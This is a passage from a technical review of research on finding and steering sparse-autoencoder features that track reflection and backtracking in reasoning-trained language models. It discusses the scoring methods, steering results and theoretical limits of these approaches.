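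Suppose a feature reaches an activation of 10 in 40% of reasoning passages and 5% of ordinary ones, and is 0 in the rest. The averages are 4 and 0.5, and with equal group sizes the pooled standard deviation is 3.79. Cohen's d is therefore 0.92, above the 0.8 conventionally considered a large effect. The AUC is 0.675 if ties count as half, and the frequency ratio is 6.8 (0.41 / 0.06, with 0.01 added to each frequency). Yet the feature is inactive in 60% of the reasoning passages, and a detector for the word "wait" could produce the same scores.

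The scores in the example are close to real ones. On one layer of Gemma-3-4B, the 100 features with the highest AUC had an average d of 0.83 and an average AUC of 0.667. To enter the top 100, a feature needed a d of at least 0.3, an AUC of at least 0.6, and a difference that was statistically significant after correction for the number of features tested. The three scores selected largely the same features on that layer.

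### How the comparison text decides what is found

The choice of text matters much more. A feature scores highly if its activation differs between the two sets for any reason. Reasoning traces differ from web pages in mathematical notation, first-person planning and question-and-answer format, as well as in how often they contain a check. Feature 282 in Gemma-3-4B, one of Ma and colleagues' candidates, is highly active on "My approach begins with identifying these stages", which announces a plan but doesn't re-examine anything.

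Changing the reasoning text also changes which features are selected. When Ma and colleagues selected 100 features with the maths traces and 100 with the general questions, the two lists shared between 11 and 32 features, depending on the Gemma-3 model and layer. If both lists had captured a general process of reasoning, they should have overlapped much more.

A high score also doesn't require a reasoning-trained model. For the top 100 features in Galichin and colleagues' SAE, the average d was 0.675 with the maths traces and 0.781 with the general questions. Llama-3.1-8B, which had no reasoning training, had higher averages of 0.851 and 1.015. The two tests used different layers and SAEs, so the gap between them means little. Llama's high scores still confirm that a model's features can separate the two kinds of text as long as the model processes them differently, even if it doesn't reason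 in the way the traces do.

Comparing reasoning traces with ordinary maths solutions might seem to solve the problem, because both contain maths. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tried this on a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Three of the researchers, Dontsov, Galichin and Tutubalina, had also worked on ReasonScore. They trained SAEs on the reward model and scored each feature by

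Scoreᵢ = āᵢ,R / (āᵢ,R + āᵢ,N + ε)

where āᵢ,R is the feature's average activation per token on traces from reasoning-trained models, āᵢ,N is its average on solutions from ordinary models, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A score above 0.7 means that the feature is at least 2.3 times as active on the traces.

The researchers combined three reasoning-trained models, four ordinary models and three datasets into 108 comparisons. They used 72 of these to find features and held back the other 36 to check them. A feature had to score above 0.7 in at least 80% of the 72 comparisons and average above 0.7 across them. Fifty features met both requirements and passed statistical tests.

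Only ten of the 50 features related to mathematical content or the way mathematical solutions unfold. Feature 5370, for example, responded to terms such as "remainder" and "perimeter". The other 40 responded to whitespace, special characters, punctuation and similar details of presentation. The statistical tests worked as intended, since these features do separate the two kinds of text, but they separate them by formatting. The reward model wasn't trained to write long traces, so its dictionary may have contained few reflection features, but the same formatting differences would affect a comparison in any model.

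ReasonScore avoids much of this by comparing parts of the same traces. A feature for LaTeX or for R1's general style does not score higher unless it is more active near the cue words. However, the method depends completely on those words. Labelling sentences by behaviour, as Venhoff and colleagues did with GPT-4o, would remove the need for a word list, although a language model might rely on the same words to assign its labels.

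Cheng and colleagues rank features by total activation volume, without any comparison text. Their top three features in the trace-trained SAE include 4416, which is active when the model writes that it is confused. Suppressing any of the three sharply reduced the LaTeX count in the output, by about 30 to 40 per 1,000 tokens, and the model almost stopped putting its final answers in the required box. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't handle reasoning and formatting in separate modules. A simpler explanation is that a feature with a very large total activation is likely to be active in many contexts, so removing it could damage much of what the model writes.

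### Comparing two versions of the same solution

In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the problem and its solution fixed and vary only how the solution is written. They took 100 problems from a maths dataset and had GPT-4.1 write two versions of each solution. The verbal version describes the steps in words, such as "simplify each term with the same base", and the symbolic version shows them as formulas, such as 5⁵ ÷ 5⁴ = 5.

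They ran both versions through the model and averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of each. With xₚ for the verbal version of problem p and yₚ for the symbolic one, feature t's score over N problems is

αₜ = (1/N) Σₚ |αₜ(xₚ) − αₜ(yₚ)|

Taking the absolute value of the difference lets features from either version rank highly. Li and colleagues considered adding the two activations instead, but this gave high scores to punctuation, which is common in both versions. Subtraction removes most of the punctuation. In OpenMOSS's layer-15 SAE for the distilled Llama model, features 19555 and 14602 respond to commas and have similar activations in both versions, so the activations nearly cancel. Feature 462, for statements about how variables are related, is much stronger in the verbal version, while feature 15593, for numeric expressions, is much stronger in the symbolic one. The researchers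 sort the features by αₜ and steer with one from the top of the list.

Because the score uses the absolute value of each difference, a feature can score high without being consistently stronger in either version. A feature that is stronger by 1 in the verbal version of half the problems and stronger by 1 in the symbolic version of the other half scores 1, the same as a feature that is always stronger by 1 in the verbal version.

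Besides features that respond to commas, subtraction would also remove any feature that tracked the logical steps regardless of wording. The two versions follow the same logic, so such a feature would be about equally active in both. Among other conditions, Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to stay active when the wording changes, so this method tends to discard features that meet that condition.

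Reflection features are at a further disadvantage because Li and colleagues deliberately chose problems easy enough not to need long reasoning, and the sample solutions go straight to the answer. If neither version contains a check, a feature for checking has near-zero activation in both, so its score is also near zero. The method can find features for verbal or symbolic mathematics, some of which may be useful for steering, but it is poorly suited to finding reflection features.

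## How do effect scores pick out features that control behaviour?

A feature can be strongly active while a model checks its work even if amplifying the feature doesn't change the trace. ReasonScore and Cohen's d can't detect this, because they use only the feature's activations, not its direction.

Amplifying a high-scoring feature may also reduce the model's performance. When Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with each of their three top-ranked features for maths traces, accuracy on AIME stayed at 26.7% with one feature and fell to 20% and 10% with the other two. Effect scores are meant to avoid selecting such features by measuring how a feature changes the model's output.

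### Detecting a word and promoting it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly make particular next tokens more likely. They first use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each feature's direction promotes most. The logit lens multiplies a vector from inside the model by the unembedding matrix, which normally produces the logits after the last layer.

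A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at the listed token that the model now ranks highest. With p for that token's probability, r for its rank and |V| for the size of the vocabulary,

P = (1 − r / |V|) · p

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

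If steering takes a listed token from almost zero probability to 0.8 and puts it first, the output score is about 0.8.

Two features from the Gemma 2 models show how input and output scores differ. Feature 8827 in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. With moderate steering, the model writes about a girl in a crowd with "her hair a mess". Feature 9508 in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Weak and medium steering have no visible effect, while strong steering makes the model repeat "school", a word that often follows "primary".

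Features for "wait" could differ in the same way. An input feature would be active on "wait" itself, while an output feature would be active just before it, perhaps on a full stop, and would make "wait" more likely. ReasonScore's windows include tokens on both sides of a cue word, so both kinds of feature could rank highly.

However, amplifying the input feature might make the model continue as if it had already written "wait", and so begin a check. The output score would not reflect this effect unless the check began with one of the 20 listed tokens.

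Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Both scores were low in the layers in between. Very few features scored highly on both.

Filtering features by output score improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark that grades steered text on the target concept, fluency and following instructions. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the 9B model's average rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The filter therefore improved results by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and only 1.2 in layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench's creators had reported.

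An interpretable feature isn't necessarily good for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects features by how much they change the model's next-token distribution. Among the features that steered well, the correlation between interpretability and steering usefulness disappeared or became negative. This matters for shortlists like Galichin and colleagues' 46 features, which people chose partly for their interpretability.

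### Filtering features by the words they promote

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply an effect score to reasoning-trained models. Their method, SAE-Steering, first filters features using the logit lens, which takes little compute, then tests the remaining features by steering with them. They trained Top-K SAEs with 65,536 entries and K = 50 on the last layer of R1-Distill-Llama-8B and of Qwen3-8B. The training text mixed chat logs and R1 traces from the same two datasets that Galichin and colleagues used.

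The method looks for features that control five strategies, each with its own keywords:

| Strategy | What the model does | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | Rephrases the problem or clarifies its conditions | problem, question, statement, reads, says |
| Procedural planning | Sets a sub-task or outlines a plan | let, need, planning, decomposition |
| Backtracking | Identifies a mistake and tries to correct it or return to an earlier step | earlier, previous, initial, back |
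| Multi-perspective verification | Checks a conclusion by another method or on specific cases | another, example, case, approach |
| Hypothesis reasoning | Makes an assumption to explore what follows | maybe, perhaps, assume, suppose, if |

To find the keywords, the first author read 100 of Qwen3-8B's responses to old AIME problems and collected 50 passages for each strategy. The researchers then chose keywords by hand from the 20 most frequent words in each set. "Wait" is not on any of the keyword lists, so a feature can't pass the filter just by promoting that word.

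The choice of keywords seems to matter only moderately. For problem understanding, three language models each proposed ten keywords, and every list included at least three of the original five. The filter still found the target features when given entirely different keywords, such as "asks" and "clarify".

Stage one computes the logit lens for all features at once:

L = W_decᵀ U

U is the unembedding matrix, with one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row of L shows how much one feature raises or lowers the logit of every token. Take entry 4 from the earlier toy dictionary, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and an invented vocabulary of five tokens:

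| Token | Its column in U | Product with (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| earlier | (0.3, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.50 |
| previous | (0.2, 0.3, −0.5) | 0.36 |
| so | (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) | 0.06 |
| the | (0.1, −0.1, 0.9) | −0.02 |
| triangle | (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3) | −0.16 |

The direction promotes "earlier" and "previous" most, and both are keywords for backtracking. A feature passes the real filter if at least two of its ten most promoted tokens are keywords for the strategy, each with a value above 0.1. This left 143 features for R1-Distill-Llama-8B (0.2% of its dictionary) and 357 for Qwen3-8B (0.5%).

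The filter is fast because it requires no text, but it doesn't account for when a feature is active. The toy feature would pass even if it were active only in articles about history, where "earlier" and "previous" are common too.

### Testing the candidates by steering

In stage two, Fang and colleagues tested each candidate feature by steering the model with it on 50 responses to AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, which they kept separate from the test set. From a point partway through each response, the model wrote two 512-token continuations, one with steering and one without. GPT-4o counted how often the target strategy appeared in each. A feature's effectiveness is the share of the 50 cases in which the strategy appeared more often with steering.

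They set the steering strength separately for each feature. Starting at 15, they lowered it in steps of one until the model stopped repeating itself, then averaged the result over the validation responses.

The filter makes this test practical. Testing 143 features on 50 responses takes 7,150 steered continuations, or about 3.7 million tokens, not counting the search for the right steering strength. Testing the whole dictionary would take about 1.7 billion tokens.

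Zero is the wrong baseline for this effectiveness score because steering with a random direction also changes the continuation and sometimes increases backtracking by chance. The language-model judges can also make mistakes. On 200 pairs of texts, they agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, and 83% for backtracking.

The researchers kept the top feature for each strategy and tested it on 200 new AIME responses, with three language models voting on the results. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the backtracking feature increased backtracking in 69% of cases. For the other features, the rate ranged from 41% for hypothesis reasoning to 88% for problem understanding. On average, the selected features worked better than contrastive directions or directly raising the keywords' logits.

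Fang and colleagues also trained SAEs on other layers of Qwen3-8B, which has 36. Stage one produced few candidates in layers 0, 3, 7 and 11, and many in layers 23, 27, 31 and 35. The average effectiveness of the three best features was low in shallow layers, but high and fairly stable past layer 20. The researchers consider this consistent with earlier findings that abstract reasoning concepts are mainly in deeper layers.

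The filter itself may explain part of this pattern. The logit lens skips the layers between a feature and the output, so it works less well in earlier layers. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested it on simple completions in Gemma-2-2B, such as the next day of the week. The logit lens never produced the right answer in layers 0 to 15, but a small trained network recovered the answers to the sequence problems from layer 5 with 91% accuracy.

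Shallow layers of Qwen3-8B could therefore contain features for backtracking that the filter can't detect. Stage two wouldn't reveal them, because it only tests features that passed stage one. But Billa found that steering these completions along a difference of averages worked only in late layers, so the weakness of shallow layers may be partly real. That result may not apply to backtracking, though, because those tasks, unlike backtracking, have one-word answers.

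### How fair is the comparison with ReasonScore?

Fang and colleagues compared their filter with ReasonScore by taking the same number of features from each and measuring precision, the share that could successfully control a reasoning strategy:

| Model | Features from each method | ReasonScore | SAE-Steering, stage one |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 143 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 357 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

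For the distilled Llama model, this means about 87 useful features rather than 47. The gap is well outside the 95% confidence intervals for both models. However, precision depends on how effective a feature must be to count as a success, and Fang and colleagues don't give that cutoff.

The choice of the last layer should favour the method, which selects features by the words they promote. Only a normalisation step and the unembedding matrix follow this layer, so the logit lens calculates almost exactly what steering will do to the next token. In the toy example, steering with a strength of 10 adds 5 to the logit of "earlier" before normalisation. No later layer processes the changed vector, so steering can affect the trace only through the model's choice of words.

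ReasonScore has no such advantage, and the last layer may suit it particularly badly. Arad and colleagues found that late-layer features seldom promote the tokens that activate them. Galichin and colleagues used ReasonScore on layer 19 of 32, many layers before the output. A comparison at that depth would be much more informative.

The choice of cue words could also have lowered ReasonScore's precision. If Fang and colleagues used the original cue words, ReasonScore would probably have missed features for problem understanding, whose keywords include "question" and "reads".

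Other work also suggests that activation scores are a poor guide to steering, and its comparison isn't biased towards the logit lens. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B with the 100 features that scored highest on statistics such as the difference in average activation. They then kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked roughly 50 to 150. Some of the 32 sets drawn this way steered better than the original 100.

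If features ranked just above and below 100 were about equally useful, a few wins in 32 attempts could happen by chance, but the ranking would then carry little information at that depth. Liu and colleagues think part of the reason is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these features get high scores and others low ones, even though their directions have similar effects. Their tests covered sentiment, toxicity and conflicts between the prompt and the model's knowledge, but not reasoning traces.

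### Estimating a feature's effect on "wait"

A better effect score for a feature in a middle layer would account for how later layers use it. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) developed such a score, called latent attribution, in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*. They applied it to a crosscoder, an autoencoder that learns one shared dictionary for two models. Their crosscoder has 32,768 features and covers the residual stream after layer 15 in both R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. Each feature has a single activation but a separate direction for each model.

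The researchers took 620 traces and cut each one just before its first "wait". At that point, let M be the total probability that the reasoning-trained model gives to the different forms of the word, such as "Wait" and "wait". The contribution of feature j is the amount by which M falls when its activation is set to zero at the last token:

mⱼ = M − M(with fⱼ = 0)

Computing this directly would take one run of the model for each feature, plus one with nothing removed, or about 20 million runs for the 620 traces. Troitskii and colleagues therefore use an estimate:

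m̂ⱼ = fⱼ · (W_dec,j · ∇M)

∇M is the gradient of M with respect to the residual stream. Its dot product with the feature's direction is the slope, or how much the probability of "wait" changes per unit of the feature's activation. One forward and one backward pass are enough to compute the slopes for every feature.

Suppose the model gives "wait" a probability of 0.30, and a feature has an activation of 3 and a slope of 0.02. Its estimated contribution is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, so deleting it should lower the probability to about 0.24. If the feature acts by adding a fixed amount to the logit of "wait", the exact probability is 0.244, so the estimate is close.

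The estimate can be far off when the model gives a token a probability near 1. If "wait" has a probability of 0.98 and a feature adds 5 to its logit, the estimated drop in probability from deleting the feature is only 0.10, because the slope of probability against logit is so shallow there. Actually deleting the feature would lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.25. The method can therefore underrate features that make "wait" almost inevitable.

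Troitskii and colleagues averaged the estimates over the traces and kept the 50 features that raise the probability of "wait" most and the 50 that lower it most. They then looked at the passages where each feature was most active. The features that promote "wait" were mostly active in backtracking and self-checking, often on "wait" or "But".

The features that suppress "wait" were active during a wider variety of behaviours, including restarting from an earlier step, expressing uncertainty and finishing the trace. Feature 1565, for example, is active on full stops at the end of the reasoning, and feature 32252 on final answers. When the researchers steered with some of these features on one sample problem, several produced behaviour that matched the passages where they are active.

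The score makes it likely that many reasoning features will appear among the suppressors, although the researchers were surprised to find so many. Probabilities add up to 1, so anything that makes another continuation more likely makes "wait" less likely. Suppose "wait" has a probability of 0.30 and "So" has 0.20. A feature that adds 1 to the logit of "So" lowers the probability of "wait" to 0.22 without changing the logit of "wait". The bottom 50 can therefore include features for almost anything else the model might do at that point. This makes the list useful for finding reasoning behaviours that don't begin with "wait", but being on it doesn't mean that a feature's role is to prevent reflection.

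### When a feature has no single effect

A feature can matter to a behaviour even if it gets a low score from deletion. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses SAEs to study the personas that language models adopt, reports a preliminary check in which deleting one feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be linked to. One reason is that the model can recover the same information from features at other tokens. Latent attribution covers only the last token before "wait". If the model detected a mistake ten tokens earlier and kept that information in several places, each feature at the last token might seem to contribute little.

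Effects can also vary with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) deleted individual features from SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and compared the changes in the logits. One group of 239 features was consistently active while the model did tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a rule stated there. Only three of these features changed the logits in a consistent direction. But deleting sets of features from the group could reduce accuracy sharply, in one case from 100% to 18%, so they did matter to the tasks.

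Hoang and colleagues point out that copying "apple" and copying "car" require raising different logits, even if the same feature supports both. A feature for rechecking an earlier step could work similarly. It might help the model return to "half that much" in the robe problem and to the number of chairs in the seating problem. Such a feature would not promote a fixed set of words, so SAE-Steering's filter would discard it. Averaging its effect on "wait" over hundreds of traces could also miss most of what it does. Both methods favour features that influence reflection through its typical vocabulary.

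### Scoring features by the final answer

Another approach is to measure a feature's effect on the outcome of the whole trace. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, call their version Integrated Policy Gradient. The model writes several traces for a problem, and each gets an advantage A, which is positive if the trace is better than the others and negative if it is worse. A feature's score for one trace is

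Scoreᵢ = Σₜ A · fᵢ(t) · gᵢ(t)

Here fᵢ(t) is the feature's activation at token t, and gᵢ(t) is the slope of the log-probability of the token the model wrote, averaged as the activations increase from zero to their actual values. A feature scores highly if it made the tokens of good traces more likely and those of bad traces less likely, even if it doesn't promote any particular word.

One test used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning-trained model in the sense used here. Deleting the top features cut accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 63% to 28.8%, while deleting random ones cut it only to 59.8%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, the score fell only from 12.1 to 10.8.

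Amplification gave smaller gains. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 66% with these features and to 64% with features chosen by Galichin and colleagues' method. The researchers reported the best configuration for each method, which tends to inflate all the results. Even random components raised accuracy on AIME from 10% to 16.7%, which is two more problems out of 30.

The features this method found were active on arithmetic such as "0.25 * 80", on phrases that begin a plan and on statements of the final answer. None of these is reflection, and the score misses checks that leave the outcome unchanged, like the one in the robe problem. But the outcome can be something other than correctness, and the researchers also used trace length. They suggest that the method could be extended to reflection. One way would be to count the checks in each trace, provided that the count didn't depend on the word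 "wait".

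## What do autoencoders trained on whole reasoning steps find?

A check is usually at least a sentence long, but an ordinary SAE processes one token's activation at a time. In the robe problem, R1 writes 2 + 1 twice, once to get the answer and once to check it. The tokens are the same, but their activations can differ because they also carry information from earlier text. However, an SAE trained on every token has to use most of its dictionary for words, grammar and subject matter.

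*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces RISE, a method for training an SAE on one activation per reasoning step.

### One activation per step

R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered 500 problems from the MATH dataset. The researchers split each response into steps at the line breaks. They then ran the model over the question and response again and kept only the residual-stream activation at each line break, which they treated as a summary of the step.

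The SAE has 2,048 dictionary entries for activations of 1,536 numbers, a ratio of 1.3, whereas Galichin and colleagues use a ratio of 16. Zhang and colleagues reason that a small dictionary should be enough because behaviours such as reflection are much less varied than language as a whole. The SAE covers a single layer, and most of the results come from the last layer.

A line break is a token, so RISE is an ordinary SAE trained on a selection of tokens. The choice matters because the model also uses the activation at a line break to pick the first word of the next step. In the last layer, that is the activation's only use. A column active at a line break could mean that the model has just checked something, or only that "Wait" is a likely next word.

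### Choosing the reflection columns

GPT-5 labelled each step as reflection, backtracking or other. Its input was that step alone, so the labels had to depend mainly on wording. Without the earlier steps, R1's second calculation of 2 + 1 would look like plain arithmetic.

The researchers compared these labels with those of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a simple keyword search. The search counted a step as reflection if it contained phrases such as "wait", "make sure" or "seems right". Every pair of methods agreed on more than 85% of steps. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the labels are reliable, but it also means a list of cue words can reproduce most of them. Steps that all the methods label "other" raise the overall figure, so it is harder to judge how closely the methods agree on reflection alone.

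The researchers then ran the labelled activations through the SAE and recorded which features reached the highest values under each label. They plotted those features' columns with UMAP, which places vectors near each other on a plane if they point in similar directions. The columns for reflection and backtracking formed compact groups, while those for other steps were scattered.

To compare layers, they used the silhouette score:

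s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a column's average distance to the rest of its own group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the score is 0.75, which indicates good separation. Scores were generally higher in later layers. Reflection and backtracking overlapped with each other much more than either did with other steps. But the researchers rescaled the scores across layers, so the results show which layers separate the groups best, but not how well.

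Columns most active in responses under 1,000 tokens also grouped separately from those most active in responses over 8,000, especially in the middle and late layers. Long responses usually contain more checks, so some of these "length" columns may be reflection columns.

RISE is only partly unsupervised. Training uses no labels, but GPT-5's labels determine which of the 2,048 columns count as reflection columns. The researchers drop any that are also strongly active on backtracking and average the rest into a single reflection vector.

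### Does the theorem apply to real activations?

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why an SAE should find true behaviour directions. It assumes that each line-break activation has the form

h = W a + ε

The columns of W are the true directions, a lists how strongly each behaviour is present, and ε is a limited amount of noise. According to the theorem, with unlimited data, any local optimum of SAE training recovers the columns of W, apart from their order and length, if four conditions hold:

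- No two directions are too similar. Their cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, is at most μ, which is below 1.
- Only k behaviours are present at once, where k is less than c/μ for some constant c.
- The SAE uses ReLU.
- Every behaviour that is present has a strength of at least α, so that noise can't hide it.

The proof's conditions on similarity and sparsity are strict. Even without noise, it requires (2k − 1)μ to be less than 1, where k is the number of behaviours present at once and μ is the highest cosine similarity between any two behaviour directions. Among 2,048 random directions in 1,536 dimensions, the highest cosine similarity is about 0.13, so the proof allows at most four behaviours at once. Real behaviours are probably less distinct than random directions. If the directions for reflection and hesitation had a cosine similarity of 0.5, the proof would allow only one behaviour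 at a time.

The proof also uses α as an upper limit on the strength of the behaviours that are present, although the theorem makes it the lower limit. Both can be true only if all these behaviours are equally strong. Suppose instead that one has strength 10 and another, at right angles to it, has strength 1. An absent behaviour with a cosine of 0.2 to the strong one and 0 to the weak one would then appear to have strength 2, so no single threshold could keep the weak behaviour and reject the absent one.

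Nobody can observe W directly, so Zhang and colleagues checked the conditions on the SAE's own dictionary. Its columns were not too similar, and few were active at once. But training penalises active features, so it favours a sparse description whether or not the model's activations are built that way. The theorem also gives no value for c, so it is hard to say what counts as sparse enough.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), however, show theoretically in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless these are so sparse that more than one is almost never active at once. In one of their examples, two features point in opposite directions and have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. The activation contains only the difference, so the SAE assigns them strengths of 0.2 and 0.

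The claim about "any local optimum" is also doubtful. In their proof, Zhang and colleagues argue that every wrong dictionary has a higher loss than the right one, but training can still get stuck at a wrong dictionary if every small change to it raises the loss. Tang (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, finds that the major kinds of SAE do have such spurious optima.

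*Position* (2025) describes another requirement from dictionary learning theory, that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. If R1 expressed doubt every time it checked a step, and never otherwise, one column for both behaviours would reconstruct the activations as well as two, with fewer active features. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is also poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet the conditions for unique recovery. The theorem is therefore weak support for the reflection vector, and the steering results matter more.

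### Scaling the component that is already there

Galichin and colleagues steer by adding a fixed amount of a feature's direction. RISE instead scales whatever amount is already present. With w for the reflection vector and the sign chosen so that a positive α amplifies reflection (this α is a steering strength, unrelated to the one in the theorem), the formula is

h′ = h + α w (wᵀh)

Suppose that an activation has just two numbers, (4, 3), and that w is (1, 0). The component along w is 4. The table shows how each steering strength changes this activation, along with the average number of reflection steps that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote on AIME25, the 30 problems of the 2025 competition:

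| Steering | α | (4, 3) becomes | Reflection steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest suppression | −1.5 | (−2, 3) | 58.6 |
| Component removed | −1 | (0, 3) | 73.6 |
| None | 0 | (4, 3) | 90.5 |
| Amplification | 1 | (8, 3) | 131.0 |
| Strongest amplification | 1.5 | (10, 3) | 166.9 |

The number of reflection steps rises steadily with steering strength, which is good evidence that the vector influences them. But removing the component completely still leaves 81% of the reflection steps, so most of them don't depend on it. The researchers counted steps rather than measuring their share of the trace, and amplification lengthened the response in their sample problem, so some of the extra reflection may come from longer traces.

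That problem asks for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3). The model wrote two reflection steps with suppression, four without steering and six with amplification, and it gave the correct answer, (3, π/2), each time.

Amplifying the component along w exaggerates the model's existing tendency at each line break, so it doesn't always push the model towards reflection. If the component is zero, it stays zero, and if it is negative, it becomes more negative. For example, when α is 1, the activation (−4, 3) becomes (−8, 3).

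Where RISE steers further limits what it can do. Zhang and colleagues change the activation only at the last token of each step, in the last layer, so the change can directly affect only the first word of the next step. If that word becomes "Wait", the model may well go on to write a check, but it does so because of the word. The results are consistent with a vector whose only connection to reflection is that it controls how steps begin.

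The vectors also worked outside mathematics. The researchers applied the same columns to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and to KnowLogic, which tests logic and common sense:

| Test | Behaviour | Suppressed | No steering | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Reflection | 45.4 | 53.2 | 62.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Backtracking | 6.5 | 11.8 | 20.3 |
| KnowLogic | Reflection | 26.0 | 35.6 | 51.0 |
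| KnowLogic | Backtracking | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.4 |

So the vectors aren't specific to mathematical content. They may still track the words used in reflection rather than reflection itself, since a distilled model can write "wait" and "alternatively" on any subject.

### A direction for confidence

Zhang and colleagues found another vector without using behaviour labels. They looked for columns that make the model more certain of its next token, which they measured by entropy:

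H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and 0.33 if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

The researchers gave every dictionary column a score, added the columns to the activation in proportion to their scores, and adjusted the scores over 1,000 rounds to minimize the average entropy. The highest-scoring columns were close together on the UMAP plot and partly overlapped with the reflection and backtracking groups. The researchers call the resulting direction a confidence vector.

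Steering with it on AIME25 cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. The reflection vector reduced reflection much less, even at its strongest suppression. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, or one problem in 30. The test is too small to show whether the removed steps were useful, since the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy of a model that solves 7 of 30 problems runs from about 12% to 41%.

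"Confidence" may also be too strong a name. At a line break in the last layer, entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the first word of the next step, not about its answer. Entropy would also be low if the model were certain to write "Wait". With the vector added, fewer steps began with "Wait" or "Alternatively", and more began with numbers and other calculation tokens. A vector that only made steps more likely to open with calculation would produce the same pattern.

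Zhang and colleagues then combined three confidence vectors, with weights learned for each problem, and compared the result with two other steering methods, SEAL and TIP.

### Encoding only what a step adds

An activation at a line break still mixes the latest step with everything before it. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to isolate the latest step. Their encoder is a small language model that reads the earlier steps and the current one and turns them into a sparse list of features. The decoder, also a language model, receives the earlier steps and these features and has to write out the current step.

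The decoder has access to the earlier steps, so the features don't need to repeat them. If the trace already includes the fact that the robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and 1 of white, the features for the next step only need to encode that the model adds the two numbers. A penalty on the total strength of the features discourages the encoder from including anything more.

This could suit reflection well. When R1 works out 2 + 1 a second time, the step is the same but its relation to the context is different, and a feature for repeating an earlier calculation could capture that. Yang and colleagues didn't test this. They built their encoders and decoders from Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which are not reasoning-trained models, and trained them on worked solutions and code. Their features describe how to reproduce the text of a step and don't come from the activations of a model that was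 reflecting.

To test whether the features still carried background from the original problem, the researchers took the features of one step and had the decoder use them with a different problem's context. Language models rated the output for independence from the original context, and the average scores were between 4.91 and 4.99 out of 5. But the researchers had instructed these judges to give a high score even to nonsense, as long as it didn't repeat the original context. The test therefore shows that the features carried over little of the background, but not that they preserved the reasoning.

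Yang and colleagues also trained small networks to predict properties of a step from its features:

| Property, on GSM8K | Simple baseline | Best token-level SAE | Step-level, Qwen | Step-level, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the step is correct (accuracy) | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Length of the step (error in tokens) | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| First token (perplexity, lower is better) | 61.0 | 61.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

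The step-level features are far better at predicting length and the first token, both of which the decoder needs to reproduce the text. Their advantage on correctness is much smaller, and on the harder MATH-500 problems the best token-level SAE did slightly better (86.9%, against 82.7% and 86.2% for the step-level features). So moving to whole steps doesn't remove the influence of wording. For example, a feature that records whether a step begins with "Wait" would be very useful to this decoder.

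The features are also not very sparse. Between 16% and 29% of them are active on an average step, compared with about 0.13% in Galichin and colleagues' SAE. This density makes it harder to link a behaviour to any single feature.

### Dictionaries small enough to read in full

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* uses far smaller dictionaries, with 5 to 50 entries. Venhoff's team collected about 430,000 sentences from traces on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and averaged the activations over each sentence. At most three features can be active per sentence, so the SAE works much like sorting sentences into groups.

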